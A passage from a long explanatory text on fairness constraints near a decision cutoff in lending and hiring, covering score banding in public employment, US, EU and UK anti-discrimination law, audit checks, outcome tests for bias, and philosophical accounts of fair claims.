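The last column divides the share of awards by the share of applications. Because the published shares are whole numbers, the small increases in this column could be due to rounding. Most of the change in who received grants came from a change in who applied. Both groups still did somewhat worse than average. The lottery treats everyone who passes the quality threshold equally, so the remaining difference must come from the threshold or from chance.

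The lottery may have attracted new applicants. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes before and after 2022. They found that the lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Similarly, a lender that customers regard as unfair might gain more from attracting new applicants than from changing its decisions about borderline ones.

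### Score bands in public hiring

Public employers in the United States have used bands of test scores in hiring and promotion. The employer treats everyone in a band as equal on the test and chooses among them by other criteria. The best-known case concerns the San Francisco Police Department, which had admitted to past discrimination and agreed in a 1979 consent decree, a court-approved settlement, to promote more women and minorities. Before using bands, the city tried changing the weights of an exam's components, but a court ruled this unlawful. New exams in 1989 again put minority candidates at a disadvantage.

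According to the federal appeals court's decision in *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (9th Cir. 1992), the city then promoted 100 people strictly in order of score and proposed to fill 15 more posts from bands. The city set the width of the bands with the measurement-error formula, which gave 4.0 points for the sergeant's exam and 5.48 for the assistant inspector's. The first band contained 52 of 747 candidates for sergeant and 71 of 831 for assistant inspector. By the court's account, the city left out the factor of √2 for comparing two people. Including it would have widened the sergeant band to about 5.7 points.

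The city used sliding bands, which moved down each time it promoted its top scorer. Suppose the highest score is 90 and the band is 4 points wide. The city can choose anyone with a score from 86 to 90. If it promotes the person with 90 and the next highest score is 89, the band then runs from 85 to 89. Nobody can lose a promotion to someone whose score is lower by more than the width of the band.

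The city first planned to choose minority candidates before anyone else in the band. This plan resembles reject option classification, since race alone would have decided most close cases. The trial court rejected the plan. The city then added professional conduct, education, and training and experience as criteria, with race as one factor among them, and both courts approved.

The police union objected that a higher scorer is still more likely to be the better candidate, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Statistically, the union had a point. If measurement errors follow a bell curve and the employer knows nothing else about two candidates, one who leads by one standard error of the difference has an 84 percent chance of having the higher true score. Treating that lead as a tie discards information. The city answered that the exam measures job performance imprecisely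 and that the extra criteria supply information the exam lacks. The trial court accepted this after hearing five experts. The city's argument depends on how well the extra criteria predict performance, and it would not support a lottery within the band.

San Francisco also used banding in its fire department under a separate consent decree, according to a California Supreme Court opinion published by SCOCAL. In 1996, California voters banned racial preferences in public employment. Banding survived, at least on paper, since the San Francisco Civil Service Commission's *Rule 202* (2022) still lists it among the defined terms for police jobs. An employer that uses bands without considering group membership should expect results closer to those of the lottery than of reject option classification, unless its other criteria favour one group.

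### Human review

When a lender sends borderline applicants to a loan officer, the effect on the groups depends entirely on what the officer decides. If the officer has 100 loans to distribute among the 250 people in the band, the overall gap could range from 3 points, if all the loans go to B, to 23 points, if they all go to A.

Officers may not reduce the gap. The experiments on aversive racism found discrimination against Black candidates specifically when the right decision was unclear. The Swiss finding that reviewers disagree most near the funding line suggests the outcome may also depend on which officer gets the file. Removing group labels helps only partly. NERC does not give assessors the personal data it collects to monitor equality, but acknowledges that they may infer some characteristics from a name or a CV.

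Even an impartial review can widen the gap. Suppose the bank reviews only the applicants it narrowly rejected and approves 30 percent from each group. It then makes 24 more loans in group A and 21 more in group B, because A has more people just below the cutoff, and the overall gap grows from 15.0 to 15.3 points. A review helps by correcting individual mistakes, such as counting a debt the applicant has already repaid. To find out whether it also helps group B, the bank should record decisions before and after review and compare them by group.

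### US law on choosing by group

Section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of job tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Reject option classification amounts to using different cutoffs, so an employer that applied it to a hiring test would almost certainly violate this section. Lending is covered by a separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex.

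It is less clear whether section 106 also forbids considering race within a band. The police union argued in *Officers for Justice* that it does, but the Ninth Circuit declined to consider the argument because the union raised it only in its final brief. The court approved the plan as a remedy for discrimination that the city had admitted, so an employer without such a history can't rely on the same reasoning.

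Later decisions have made the use of race riskier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that an employer may discard results for that reason only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. An employer should therefore decide how to treat close scores before it sees how each group did. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the court held that members of majority groups who sue for discrimination do not have to meet a higher standard than other plaintiffs.

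The federal government has also retreated from disparate impact in employment. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute. The opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent. The Justice Department says the opinion helps carry out the president's order.

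The opinion would make it much harder to force an employer to adopt bands or a lottery. Under the guidelines it rejects, employers should choose the selection method with the smaller disparity when two methods are about equally valid, and the Ninth Circuit relied on this rule when it approved San Francisco's bands. Under the opinion, someone who challenges a test has to prove that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the challenge fails. The police union's argument about higher scorers would probably be enough to make banding debatable.

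The opinion may also affect methods that don't use group membership. It states that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if the employer uses it to change the racial balance. On this view, an employer may lawfully introduce a lottery because the scores can't separate people, but not to hire more people from group B. In support, the Office of Legal Counsel cites a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights and Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. Neither was a ruling on hiring lotteries.

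The opinion does not change the statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, including under state law. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stops checking its acceptance gap because federal enforcement has weakened could still lose a private lawsuit.

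Other changes followed within weeks. On June 30, the EEOC withdrew decades-old documents on voluntary affirmative action (Law360, *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*). It has also proposed withdrawing its guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring and sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also cut back its use of disparate impact (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*).

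### Tie-breaks in European and UK law

European Union law gives employers more freedom to use sex as a tie-break. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a Bremen rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule from another German state because that rule let a man get the job if reasons specific to him tipped the balance in his favor. The employer therefore had to consider each candidate individually.

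In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a Swedish regulation that let universities appoint a qualified woman over a better-qualified man as long as the difference in their qualifications was not too great. It allowed a preference between candidates whose merits were "equivalent or substantially equivalent," provided that the employer assessed everyone's circumstances objectively. An employer could argue that two scores are substantially equivalent if they differ by less than the measurement error. Reject option classification would still fail the court's test because it applies automatically, without considering individual circumstances.

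In Great Britain, section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group who is "as qualified as" another candidate. The preference must be a proportionate way of addressing the disadvantage, and the employer must not have a policy of favouring that group. A rule that automatically favoured everyone from the group within a band of scores would be such a policy.

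Cheshire Police lost a 2019 employment tribunal case because it had used too wide a band. The force treated all 127 candidates who had passed its interview as equal and then gave preference to those from underrepresented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom it had turned down, brought the case. The tribunal did not believe that all 127 were equally qualified merely because they had passed the same interview. An employer that wants to use section 159 therefore needs more evidence than a common pass mark that the particular candidates it compares are equally qualified.

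## Checking what the constraint leaves out

To check whether a model that passes a fairness test near the cutoff is also fair elsewhere, an auditor needs every applicant's score, group and decision from before and after the bank added the constraint. The auditor also needs the repayment records of everyone who got a loan.

### Acceptance rates across the whole range

The auditor should start by counting how many people from each group are clear accepts, narrow accepts, narrow rejects and clear rejects, and how many would get a loan at other cutoffs. For the bell-curve scores, the acceptance rates are:

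| Cutoff | Group A | Group B | Difference | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 86% | 75% | 11 points | 0.87 |
| 590 | 68% | 53% | 15 points | 0.78 |
| 620 | 45% | 30% | 15 points | 0.67 |
| 650 | 23% | 13% | 10 points | 0.56 |
| 680 | 9% | 4% | 5 points | 0.46 |

As the cutoff rises from 620 to 680, the difference between the shares of applicants from A and B who reach it shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5. But applicants from B go from being two thirds as likely as those from A to reach the cutoff to being less than half as likely. If the bank offers its best interest rate to people above 680, looking only at the difference makes that disparity seem minor.

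*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), an evaluation in eight domains, treats a difference in acceptance rates below 10 percentage points as broadly acceptable, but only as a research convention. An auditor shouldn't apply that limit to the boundary gap, because in the original example the gap can't exceed 6 points and would always pass.

The same evaluation fixes in advance which group's rate is the numerator of the ratio. Suppose the bank overcorrects and accepts 30 percent of A and 45 percent of B. Dividing B's rate by A's now gives 1.5 instead of 0.67. An auditor who always divided the lower rate by the higher one would get 0.67 both times and miss the reversal.

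The evaluation also compares error rates, because two groups with equal acceptance rates can have different error rates when one group repays more often. Suppose again that 400 people in A and 250 in B would repay, and that the bank accepts 400 from each group. Even with perfect predictions, it lends to 150 people in B who will default and to no one in A who will.

### People who move without crossing the cutoff

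Suppose the new model raises the scores of 20 of A's narrow accepts until they are clear accepts. Each group now has 40 people in the strip above the cutoff, so the boundary gap falls from 2 points to zero. But those 20 people already had loans, and nobody else's decision changed. Other changes have the same effect on the boundary gap:

| Change | Boundary gap | Acceptance gap | Who gains or loses a loan |
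|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | 15 points | Nobody |
| 20 of A's narrow accepts become clear accepts | 0 | 15 points | Nobody |
| 20 of A's narrow accepts become rejects | 0 | 13 points | 20 people from A lose |
| 20 of B's narrow rejects become narrow accepts | 0 | 13 points | 20 people from B gain |

To tell these cases apart, the auditor should score the same applicants with both models and record each person's position before and after. Totals aren't enough, because opposite movements cancel out. If 50 of B's narrow rejects gain loans and 30 of B's narrow accepts lose them, B's total rises by only 20, although 80 people get a different decision. The 30 who lose loans belong to the group the constraint was supposed to help.

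Some people would cross the cutoff even without a constraint, because retraining alone changes decisions near it. The auditor can estimate how many by retraining the original model several times. If about 70 people cross each time, retraining alone may account for most of the 80 changed decisions.

People can't leave a band of ranks in this way, because the band always contains the same share of each group. A disparity can still grow outside the band, since the constraint of He and colleagues doesn't limit scores there. Suppose the bank matches the groups' scores between the top 25 percent and the top 50 percent of each group, but the share of B above 680 falls from 4 percent to 2 percent. The model still satisfies the constraint, but half as many people from B qualify for the best interest rate.

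### Scores that underrate one group

These checks rely on the scores being accurate. Suppose instead that the model scores every applicant from B 20 points too low. In the bell-curve example, the two groups would then be equally qualified, and the error would explain the whole acceptance gap. It would lead to 150 people from B being denied a loan. About 73 of them score between 610 and 620. The other 77 or so score between 600 and 610, so even a two-sided band would leave them out.

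A constraint on the boundary gap would do little for people who are wrongly rejected. With these scores, about 78 people from A and 66 from B are in the strip from 620 to 630. Accepting 12 more people from B would close the gap but still leave 138 wrongly rejected.

Repayment records can reveal the flaw, because borrowers with the same score would repay equally often if scores meant the same thing in both groups. Suppose that in group A, repayment chances rise from 88 percent at a score of 610 to 92 percent at 630, so each 10 points adds 2 percentage points. A's narrow accepts repay about 91 percent of the time. B's narrow accepts should have scored 20 points higher, so they repay about 95 percent of the time.

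With so few borrowers, a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance. To detect it, the bank would need about 310 narrowly accepted borrowers from each group, which means nearly 5,000 applicants from B. The bank may have to combine several years of records or compare borrowers across all scores.

The bank also has a financial reason to check. The model predicts that people from B who score between 600 and 610 have an average repayment chance of 87 percent, which implies a loss of $300 per loan. Their true chance is about 91 percent, so the bank would earn about $100 per loan.

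Repayment records still cover only people who received loans, as Gaebler and Goel note in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024). If the flaw affects mainly people with short credit histories, and the bank accepts few of them, its records may not show the problem. The bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of applicants below the cutoff. If the scores are right, lending to all of the roughly 150 narrow rejects would cost about $15,000 in expected profit. The sample would have to extend further down to reach the 77 people who score below 610.

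Courts sometimes produce similar data without an experiment. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the nearly random assignment of defendants to judges in New York City. Lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would detain, which helps researchers estimate the average risk of misconduct in each racial group, including among people who stay in jail. The study attributes two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions. A bank could try this method if it randomly assigned applications to loan officers with different approval rates.

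The outcome may also be biased. If staff phone late payers from A before they default but don't phone those from B, B's borrowers will look less reliable in the records than they would with the same help. Comparing repayment rates could then hide the model's 20-point flaw.

### Applicants in the wrong order within a group

A model can be right about applicants as a whole and still rank the members of one group in the wrong order. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, prove that a calibrated model with a cutoff can reject the more qualified people in a group and accept the less qualified. Suppose the cutoff is a 90 percent chance of repayment and 800 applicants are close to it:

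| Predicted chance | Decision | A who would repay | B who would repay | All who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Reject | 261 of 300 (87%) | 91 of 100 (91%) | 352 of 400 (88%) |
| 92% | Accept | 279 of 300 (93%) | 89 of 100 (89%) | 368 of 400 (92%) |

The predictions are correct for applicants as a whole, and the bank accepts half of the borderline applicants from each group. Yet the people it accepts from B are less likely to repay than those it rejects from B. The auditor can look for this by checking whether repayment rises with the score within each group, although that again requires outcomes for some applicants below the cutoff.

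Okati and colleagues correct the problem by merging neighbouring scores until the order is right in every group. Here, all 800 people would get a score of 90 percent, which is accurate for both groups, and the bank could choose among them by lottery. In tests on US Census data, people from minority groups could have a significant chance of being affected by the problem. Merging often fixed the order while making the scores only slightly less precise and the shortlist only slightly longer.

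### Outcome tests and infra-marginality

Bank examiners call any close case marginal. Economists use the word only for borrowers whom the bank accepts but would reject if it were slightly stricter. Gary Becker proposed using these borrowers' outcomes to test for discrimination. If marginal borrowers from group B repay more often than those from group A, the bank has held group B to a higher standard.

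Most data don't identify the marginal borrowers, so researchers often compare everyone who was accepted. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, use police searches to show how this can go wrong. Suppose some white drivers have a 1 percent chance of carrying contraband and others a 75 percent chance, while for Black drivers the chances are 1 and 50 percent. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, so they find contraband in 75 percent of searches of white drivers and 50 percent of searches of Black drivers. They apply the same standard to everyone, but the lower rate makes it look as if they search Black drivers on weaker evidence. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because most of the people searched are far above the threshold, by an amount that differs between groups.

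The same averages can even support opposite conclusions. In another of the paper's examples, officers search 71 percent of "red" drivers and find contraband in 39 percent of those searches. For "blue" drivers, the figures are 64 and 44 percent. These numbers are consistent with a search threshold of 30 percent for red drivers and 35 percent for blue drivers, which discriminates against red drivers. If guilt is easier to judge in the blue group, they are also consistent with a threshold of 30 percent for red drivers and 25 percent for blue drivers, which discriminates against blue drivers.

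Simoiu and colleagues responded with a statistical model that estimates the thresholds and the distributions of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the simple test's results misleading in practice.

Gaebler and Goel's simpler solution is to compare acceptance rates as well as outcomes. If the bank accepts people from B less often, and B's borrowers repay more often, B faced a higher bar. The proof requires that the share of applicants who belong to B either never falls or never rises as the chance of repayment increases. That condition fails in the second red-and-blue case, where the blue group has more people at both extremes. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school applicants, criminal defendants and police stops.

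If the bank's model underrates B by 20 points, this test gives the right answer. The bank accepts fewer people from B, and those it accepts repay more often than A's borrowers. If the scores are right, B's borrowers repay slightly less often than A's. The two comparisons then give different results, so the auditor can't conclude that B faced a higher bar.

The combined test doesn't adjust acceptance rates for applicants' characteristics. Such adjustments can hide discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders avoid minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that adjusts for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though the lenders discriminate by neighbourhood.

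### Marginal outcomes in bail decisions

Researchers can study marginal cases directly if they have the right data. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017) uses cases from Miami and Philadelphia, where courts assign defendants to bail judges almost at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and police rearrest 15 of them. A lenient judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and police rearrest 19. The 10 extra releases led to 4 extra rearrests, so the rearrest rate at the margin is about 40 percent, well above the lenient judge's average of 27 percent.

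The study applied a more elaborate version of this calculation to 177 judges. It estimated that marginal white defendants were 18.0 percentage points more likely than marginal Black defendants to be rearrested before their cases ended, which implies that judges were releasing white defendants who posed a greater risk. A simple comparison of averages found no bias against Black defendants.

The researchers think the judges misjudged risk because of stereotypes and were not necessarily prejudiced. Both Black and white judges showed the bias, and inexperienced judges showed more of it.

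Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, clarifies what such a result proves. The quantity of interest is

β = (average outcome of marginal white defendants) − (average outcome of marginal Black defendants)

where the outcome is misconduct after release. Hull proves that if β is not zero, the judge's decisions can't come from accurate predictions of misconduct with the same bar for everyone, even if the judge uses race to make the predictions. The reason could be prejudice, which leads the judge to set different bars, or false beliefs about one group. The value of β generally can't distinguish between them. It can also differ from zero if the judge accurately predicts something other than misconduct.

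The interpretation depends on how one defines bias. According to Hull, *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, by Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, defines it relative to the information a particular decision maker has, and its version of the test needs a stronger assumption about how decisions relate to outcomes.

A β of zero does not rule out discrimination. A judge who accurately uses race to predict misconduct and applies the same risk threshold to everyone passes the test, but treating people differently because of race may be illegal. In an earlier version of the New York study, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found evidence of both this kind of discrimination and racial bias. They concluded that outcome tests can't rule out every violation of US anti-discrimination law.

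### Equal numbers and equal standards

The boundary gap depends on how many people from each group score just above the cutoff, whereas a marginal outcome test depends on how often they repay. Either can be equal when the other is not:

| | Narrow accepts from A | Narrow accepts from B | Repayment at the cutoff, A | Repayment at the cutoff, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal standards, unequal numbers | 60 | 40 | 90% | 90% |
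| Equal numbers, unequal standards | 60 | 60 | 90% | 94% |

Requiring parity can make standards more or less equal. To accept 37.5 percent of each group in the bell-curve example, the bank needs a cutoff of 630 for A and 610 for B, or an adjustment of the scores that has the same effect. If the original scores are right, borrowers at the cutoff repay 92 percent of the time in A and 88 percent in B, so by an outcome test the bank now holds A to a higher standard.

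If the model underrates B by 20 points, the marginal borrower from B should also have scored 630. The marginal borrowers from both groups then repay 92 percent of the time, and the adjustment has made the standards equal. The decisions are the same in both cases, so the auditor needs repayment data to know whether the constraint corrected a double standard or created one.

### Subgroups within each group

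A constraint that compares only A with B can miss disparities between men and women within each group. Suppose each group has 500 women and 500 men, with the following numbers of narrow accepts:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Group B | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The boundary gap is zero between groups A and B and between women and men. But 2 percent of women in A are in the strip, compared with 10 percent of men in A.

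Comparing many small subgroups will also show some differences due to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a measure called significant excess, which counts only the part of a difference that exceeds its margin of error. Here, 2 percent of women in A are in the strip, compared with 7.3 percent of everyone else. The difference is 5.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3.5 to 7.1, so the significant excess is about 3.5 points.

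With a tenth as many people and the same percentages, the interval would include zero, so the significant excess would be zero, but only because there would be too little data to establish a disparity. The auditor should therefore also report the original difference and the size of each subgroup.

### Warnings from the methods' developers

Charpentier and colleagues warn that an institution could use constraints like theirs as a superficial "fairness compliance" layer without addressing structural harms. A bank could truthfully announce a boundary gap of zero after moving 20 of A's narrowly accepted applicants further above the threshold. They also raise concerns about the privacy of the group data the method needs, and about unexpected incentives if adjusted scores jump near a threshold.

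Besides testing other thresholds, they recommend checking errors, the extremes of the distribution and subgroups. They also advise institutions to document how they collect and protect data on sensitive attributes, and to keep monitoring the model once it is in use. Monitoring matters because applicants change. If the bank keeps its cutoffs of 630 and 610 and B's scores rise by 10 points the next year, parity becomes a gap of about 8 percentage points in B's favour.

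Le Nhat and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen threshold or share can allocate resources in unintended ways or "mask deeper structural inequities." They call for expert oversight and validation specific to each field.

These safeguards are sensible, but an institution that wants a flattering result can ignore them. He and colleagues advise choosing the range where the unconstrained model is most unfair, which makes it harder to pick a convenient one. It would be even better if someone outside the bank chose the range before seeing the new model's results.

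### What an audit report should contain

- The band, the reason for it, who chose it and when, and the results for other bands.
- The number of people from each group in every region, and acceptance rates at a range of cutoffs, as both differences and ratios.
- The number of people who gained a loan, lost one, or moved into or out of the band without a change in the decision, with the number who would cross the cutoff after ordinary retraining.
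- Repayment rates by score and group, including any loans the bank made at random below the cutoff.
- The result of a marginal or combined outcome test, with the assumptions behind it.
- The same figures for subgroups, with the size of each subgroup and the margins of error.
- The outcomes that nobody knows, such as whether most rejected applicants would have repaid.
- The date of the next check, and the change in acceptance rates that would trigger an earlier one.

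## Requiring fairness for other subsets of people

Several widely used fairness criteria apply to only part of the population, such as people who would repay a loan or people whom the bank turned down. They choose that group in different ways and exclude everyone else for different reasons. Some of those reasons also support constraints near the cutoff, while others count against them.

### People who would repay

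Equal opportunity, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, covers only people who would repay. Suppose, for this section, that 500 applicants from group A and 350 from group B would do so:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted among those who would repay | 400 of 500 (80%) | 280 of 350 (80%) |
| Accepted among those who would default | 50 of 500 (10%) | 20 of 650 (3%) |
| Accepted overall | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

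Equal opportunity again holds despite the 15-point acceptance gap. It places no requirement on decisions about the 1,150 applicants who would default, more than half of the total.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) write in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* that a bank adopting this criterion assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone, that only people who repay have a legitimate claim to one, and that what happens to the others doesn't matter. They think all three assumptions are open to dispute. For example, a loan can harm someone who can't repay it, and equal opportunity doesn't restrict how that harm is distributed between the two groups.

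### People alike in a legitimate factor

Conditional parity requires equal acceptance rates among people who share some factor L that the bank may legitimately consider:

P(f(X) ≥ 0 | L = l, Z = A) = P(f(X) ≥ 0 | L = l, Z = B)

Suppose L is the size of an applicant's debts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted among those with low debts | 390 of 600 (65%) | 195 of 300 (65%) |
| Accepted among those with high debts | 60 of 400 (15%) | 105 of 700 (15%) |
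| Accepted overall | 45% | 30% |

Conditional parity holds at both levels of debt, and the acceptance gap exists only because more people in B have high debts. Whether this excuses the gap depends on why they do. If lenders had charged people in B higher interest for years, the bank would be using the result of past unfairness to justify a present disparity.

A bank could also require parity only among people with low debts. Baumann and Heitz allow for this by letting the user declare some values of the factor morally irrelevant. Adding factors also weakens the criterion. If the bank compares only people with the same debts, income, job and payment history, it will soon have no two applicants to compare, and the criterion will require nothing.

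### Rejected people who could qualify

*Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes a criterion for people whom the model rejects. The same share of rejected people in each group must be able to reach the cutoff with a limited amount of effort. Effort means improving features that a person can change and that are relevant to the outcome, such as salary or grades. Changing one's marital status to get a better score does not count, and age and race are excluded because nobody can change them. The user sets the limit on effort and can count harder changes as more effort. For graduate admissions, publishing another paper would count as more effort than raising a grade average.

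The paper motivates this with an example of 12 loan applicants, six from each of two groups. The model accepts three from each, so demographic parity holds, but the rejected people in one group are much further from the boundary than those in the other. They would have to work harder to get a loan, and may give up trying.

In the bank example, suppose the people within reach of the cutoff are exactly the narrow rejects. They are 80 of the 550 people the bank rejects from A (14.5 percent) and 70 of the 700 it rejects from B (10 percent), so equal improvability fails by 4.5 points. An older criterion, bounded effort, divides by the whole group instead. Its figures are 8 and 7 percent, a difference of only 1 point. The two are connected by a simple product:

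share of group within reach = share of group rejected × share of rejected people within reach

For A, this is 0.55 × 0.145 = 0.08. If two of the three quantities are equal across groups, so is the third, as long as none is zero. The paper proves that a model that satisfies any two of demographic parity, equal improvability and bounded effort therefore satisfies all three. A bank whose acceptance rates differ between groups can't satisfy both equal improvability and bounded effort.

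Equal improvability covers only people without loans, whereas the boundary gap covers only people who score just above the cutoff and already have loans. It measures distance from the cutoff in effort rather than points. If two applicants are both 8 points short, one may just need to pay off a credit card, while the other may need five more years of credit history.

A related criterion, equal recourse, compares the average effort that rejected people would need to be accepted, but one person can greatly raise the average. If 99 applicants each have to pay off $1,000 and one has to pay off $901,000, the average is $10,000. Equal improvability avoids this by counting how many rejected people could be accepted with a limited amount of effort, but it ignores how much effort the others would need.

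In simulations over several rounds, models trained for equal improvability helped make the groups' features more alike. These results depend on the assumption that every rejected person makes the same amount of effort and uses it as well as possible, which people with less money or time may not be able to do.

### Many subgroups at once

In 2018, Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu instead proposed subgroup fairness, which requires parity for a large collection of subgroups at once, such as every combination of race, sex and age. They wanted to prevent what they call fairness gerrymandering, in which parity by race and by sex hides much worse treatment of, say, Black women.

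Matching totals can hide other kinds of unfairness too. *Everything is Relative* (2021) describes a fictitious college that accepts 25 percent of applicants from each of two schools, even though its admissions process is obviously biased. A college could arrive at these equal rates by giving every applicant from one school the same chance and accepting only the children of its graduates from the other.

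No model can achieve parity for every possible subset, because one subset consists of the people it rejects. Kearns and his co-authors therefore limit the requirement to subgroups that a chosen class of rules can describe. They also multiply each subgroup's disparity by its size:

(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate|

The bank accepts 37.5 percent of all applicants. Group B is half of the population and has an acceptance rate of 30 percent, so its violation is 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75 points. A subgroup that makes up 1 percent of applicants and never gets a loan has a violation of 0.01 × 37.5 = 0.375 points, a tenth as much. A bank that tolerated violations of up to 1 point would have to address group B's violation but could ignore the subgroup's. The criterion therefore gives small subgroups little protection, although it aims to leave nobody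 out. Weighting by size is still statistically sensible, because estimates for small subgroups are unreliable.

### Who has a claim

Baumann and colleagues offer a framework for comparing these choices. It divides a group fairness criterion into four parts: the benefit or harm that people receive, the groups to compare, the features that give people different claims to the benefit (the "claim differentiator"), and the pattern of distribution that counts as just. The claim differentiator is repayment for equal opportunity and the legitimate factor for conditional parity, while demographic parity has none.

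For a constraint that covers only people near the cutoff, the differentiator would have to be a person's score or rank. That is hard to defend in terms of claims, because need, merit or desert can give someone a stronger claim, but being close to a cutoff is none of these. If a higher score reflects a stronger claim, an applicant who scores 700 has a stronger claim to a loan than one who scores 622, yet the constraint covers only the applicant with 622. Supporters of such constraints therefore need another reason to leave out the applicant with 700.

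The philosopher John Broome also bases his theory of fairness on claims, which he understands as duties owed to particular people. He thinks fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A bank can't partly accept an applicant, so when there are too few loans, Broome would hold a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better chances. If borderline applicants have equal claims, his theory supports an equal lottery among them more directly than it supports parity between groups.

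The philosopher Sune Holm argued that several parity criteria are applications of Broome's principle. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro (2023) replies that they are not, because the principle concerns each individual's chances, whereas the criteria only guarantee ratios in a population. In the debt example, the bank accepts 65 percent of low-debt applicants from each group, but with a fixed model and cutoff, the same 195 low-debt applicants from B would get loans every time and the other 105 never would.

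Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2015) object in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths* that it is almost impossible to calculate how much weight each person should have in the lottery. The objection is less serious near the cutoff, where the bank only has to judge that claims are roughly equal. Over the whole range, the bank would have to decide whether someone with a 90 percent chance of repaying has a claim 1.5 times as strong as someone with a 60 percent chance.

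Broome's principle compares all claimants, whereas a partial constraint compares only those inside the chosen subset. If someone outside the subset has a claim, satisfying the constraint doesn't show that the bank treated that person fairly relative to people inside it. It also doesn't show that anyone's claim was met. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that withholding a good from everyone with an equal claim is perfectly fair on Broome's account. Similarly, a bank could satisfy the constraint by rejecting every borderline applicant from both groups.

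According to *To Be Fair: Claims Have Amounts and Strengths*, several later philosophers hold that fairness also has a part that doesn't depend on comparisons. On this view, someone denied a loan they would have repaid can complain of unfairness even if the bank made that mistake equally often in every group.

### People without a claim

If a person has no claim to a benefit, a criterion for distributing it can leave them out without treating them unfairly. This reasoning can't justify leaving out top scorers, who usually have the strongest claims. Le Nhat and colleagues suggest that in subsidized housing and financial aid, fairness may be needed mainly among the top-ranked people who are eligible. If the ranking reflects need, these are the people the programmes are meant to help.

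The justification applies better to people far below the cutoff, but only if the score is accurate. In the example, the bank turns away 100 people from A who would have repaid. Only 80 people from A are narrow rejects, so at least 20 of the 100 scored well below the cutoff. By the standard of equal opportunity, they have as good a claim as the 400 repayers the bank accepted. The bank's model can't identify them, but that doesn't weaken their claim.

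### People the decision does not affect

Baumann and Heitz observe that parity is unnecessary for people who are indifferent to the decision. For example, if people who would default were equally well off with and without a loan, a bank that had chosen equalized odds could drop the part that applies to them.

Supporters of constraints near the cutoff make a similar point about top scorers, but those applicants are not indifferent, because they want the loan. Leaving them out of the constraint is harmless only because they will get the loan anyway. That reason does not apply to clear rejects, who also want the loan but won't get it.

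In some cases, this ground points away from the borderline altogether. Baumann and colleagues describe a cancer drug that costs a patient nothing in health if it has no side effects, but costs the equivalent of 0.8 years of healthy life if it does. Going untreated costs 0.4 years. For a patient with a chance p of avoiding side effects, the expected gain from treatment is 0.8p − 0.4:

| Chance of avoiding side effects | Expected gain in healthy years |
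|---|---|
| 30% | −0.16 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.32 |

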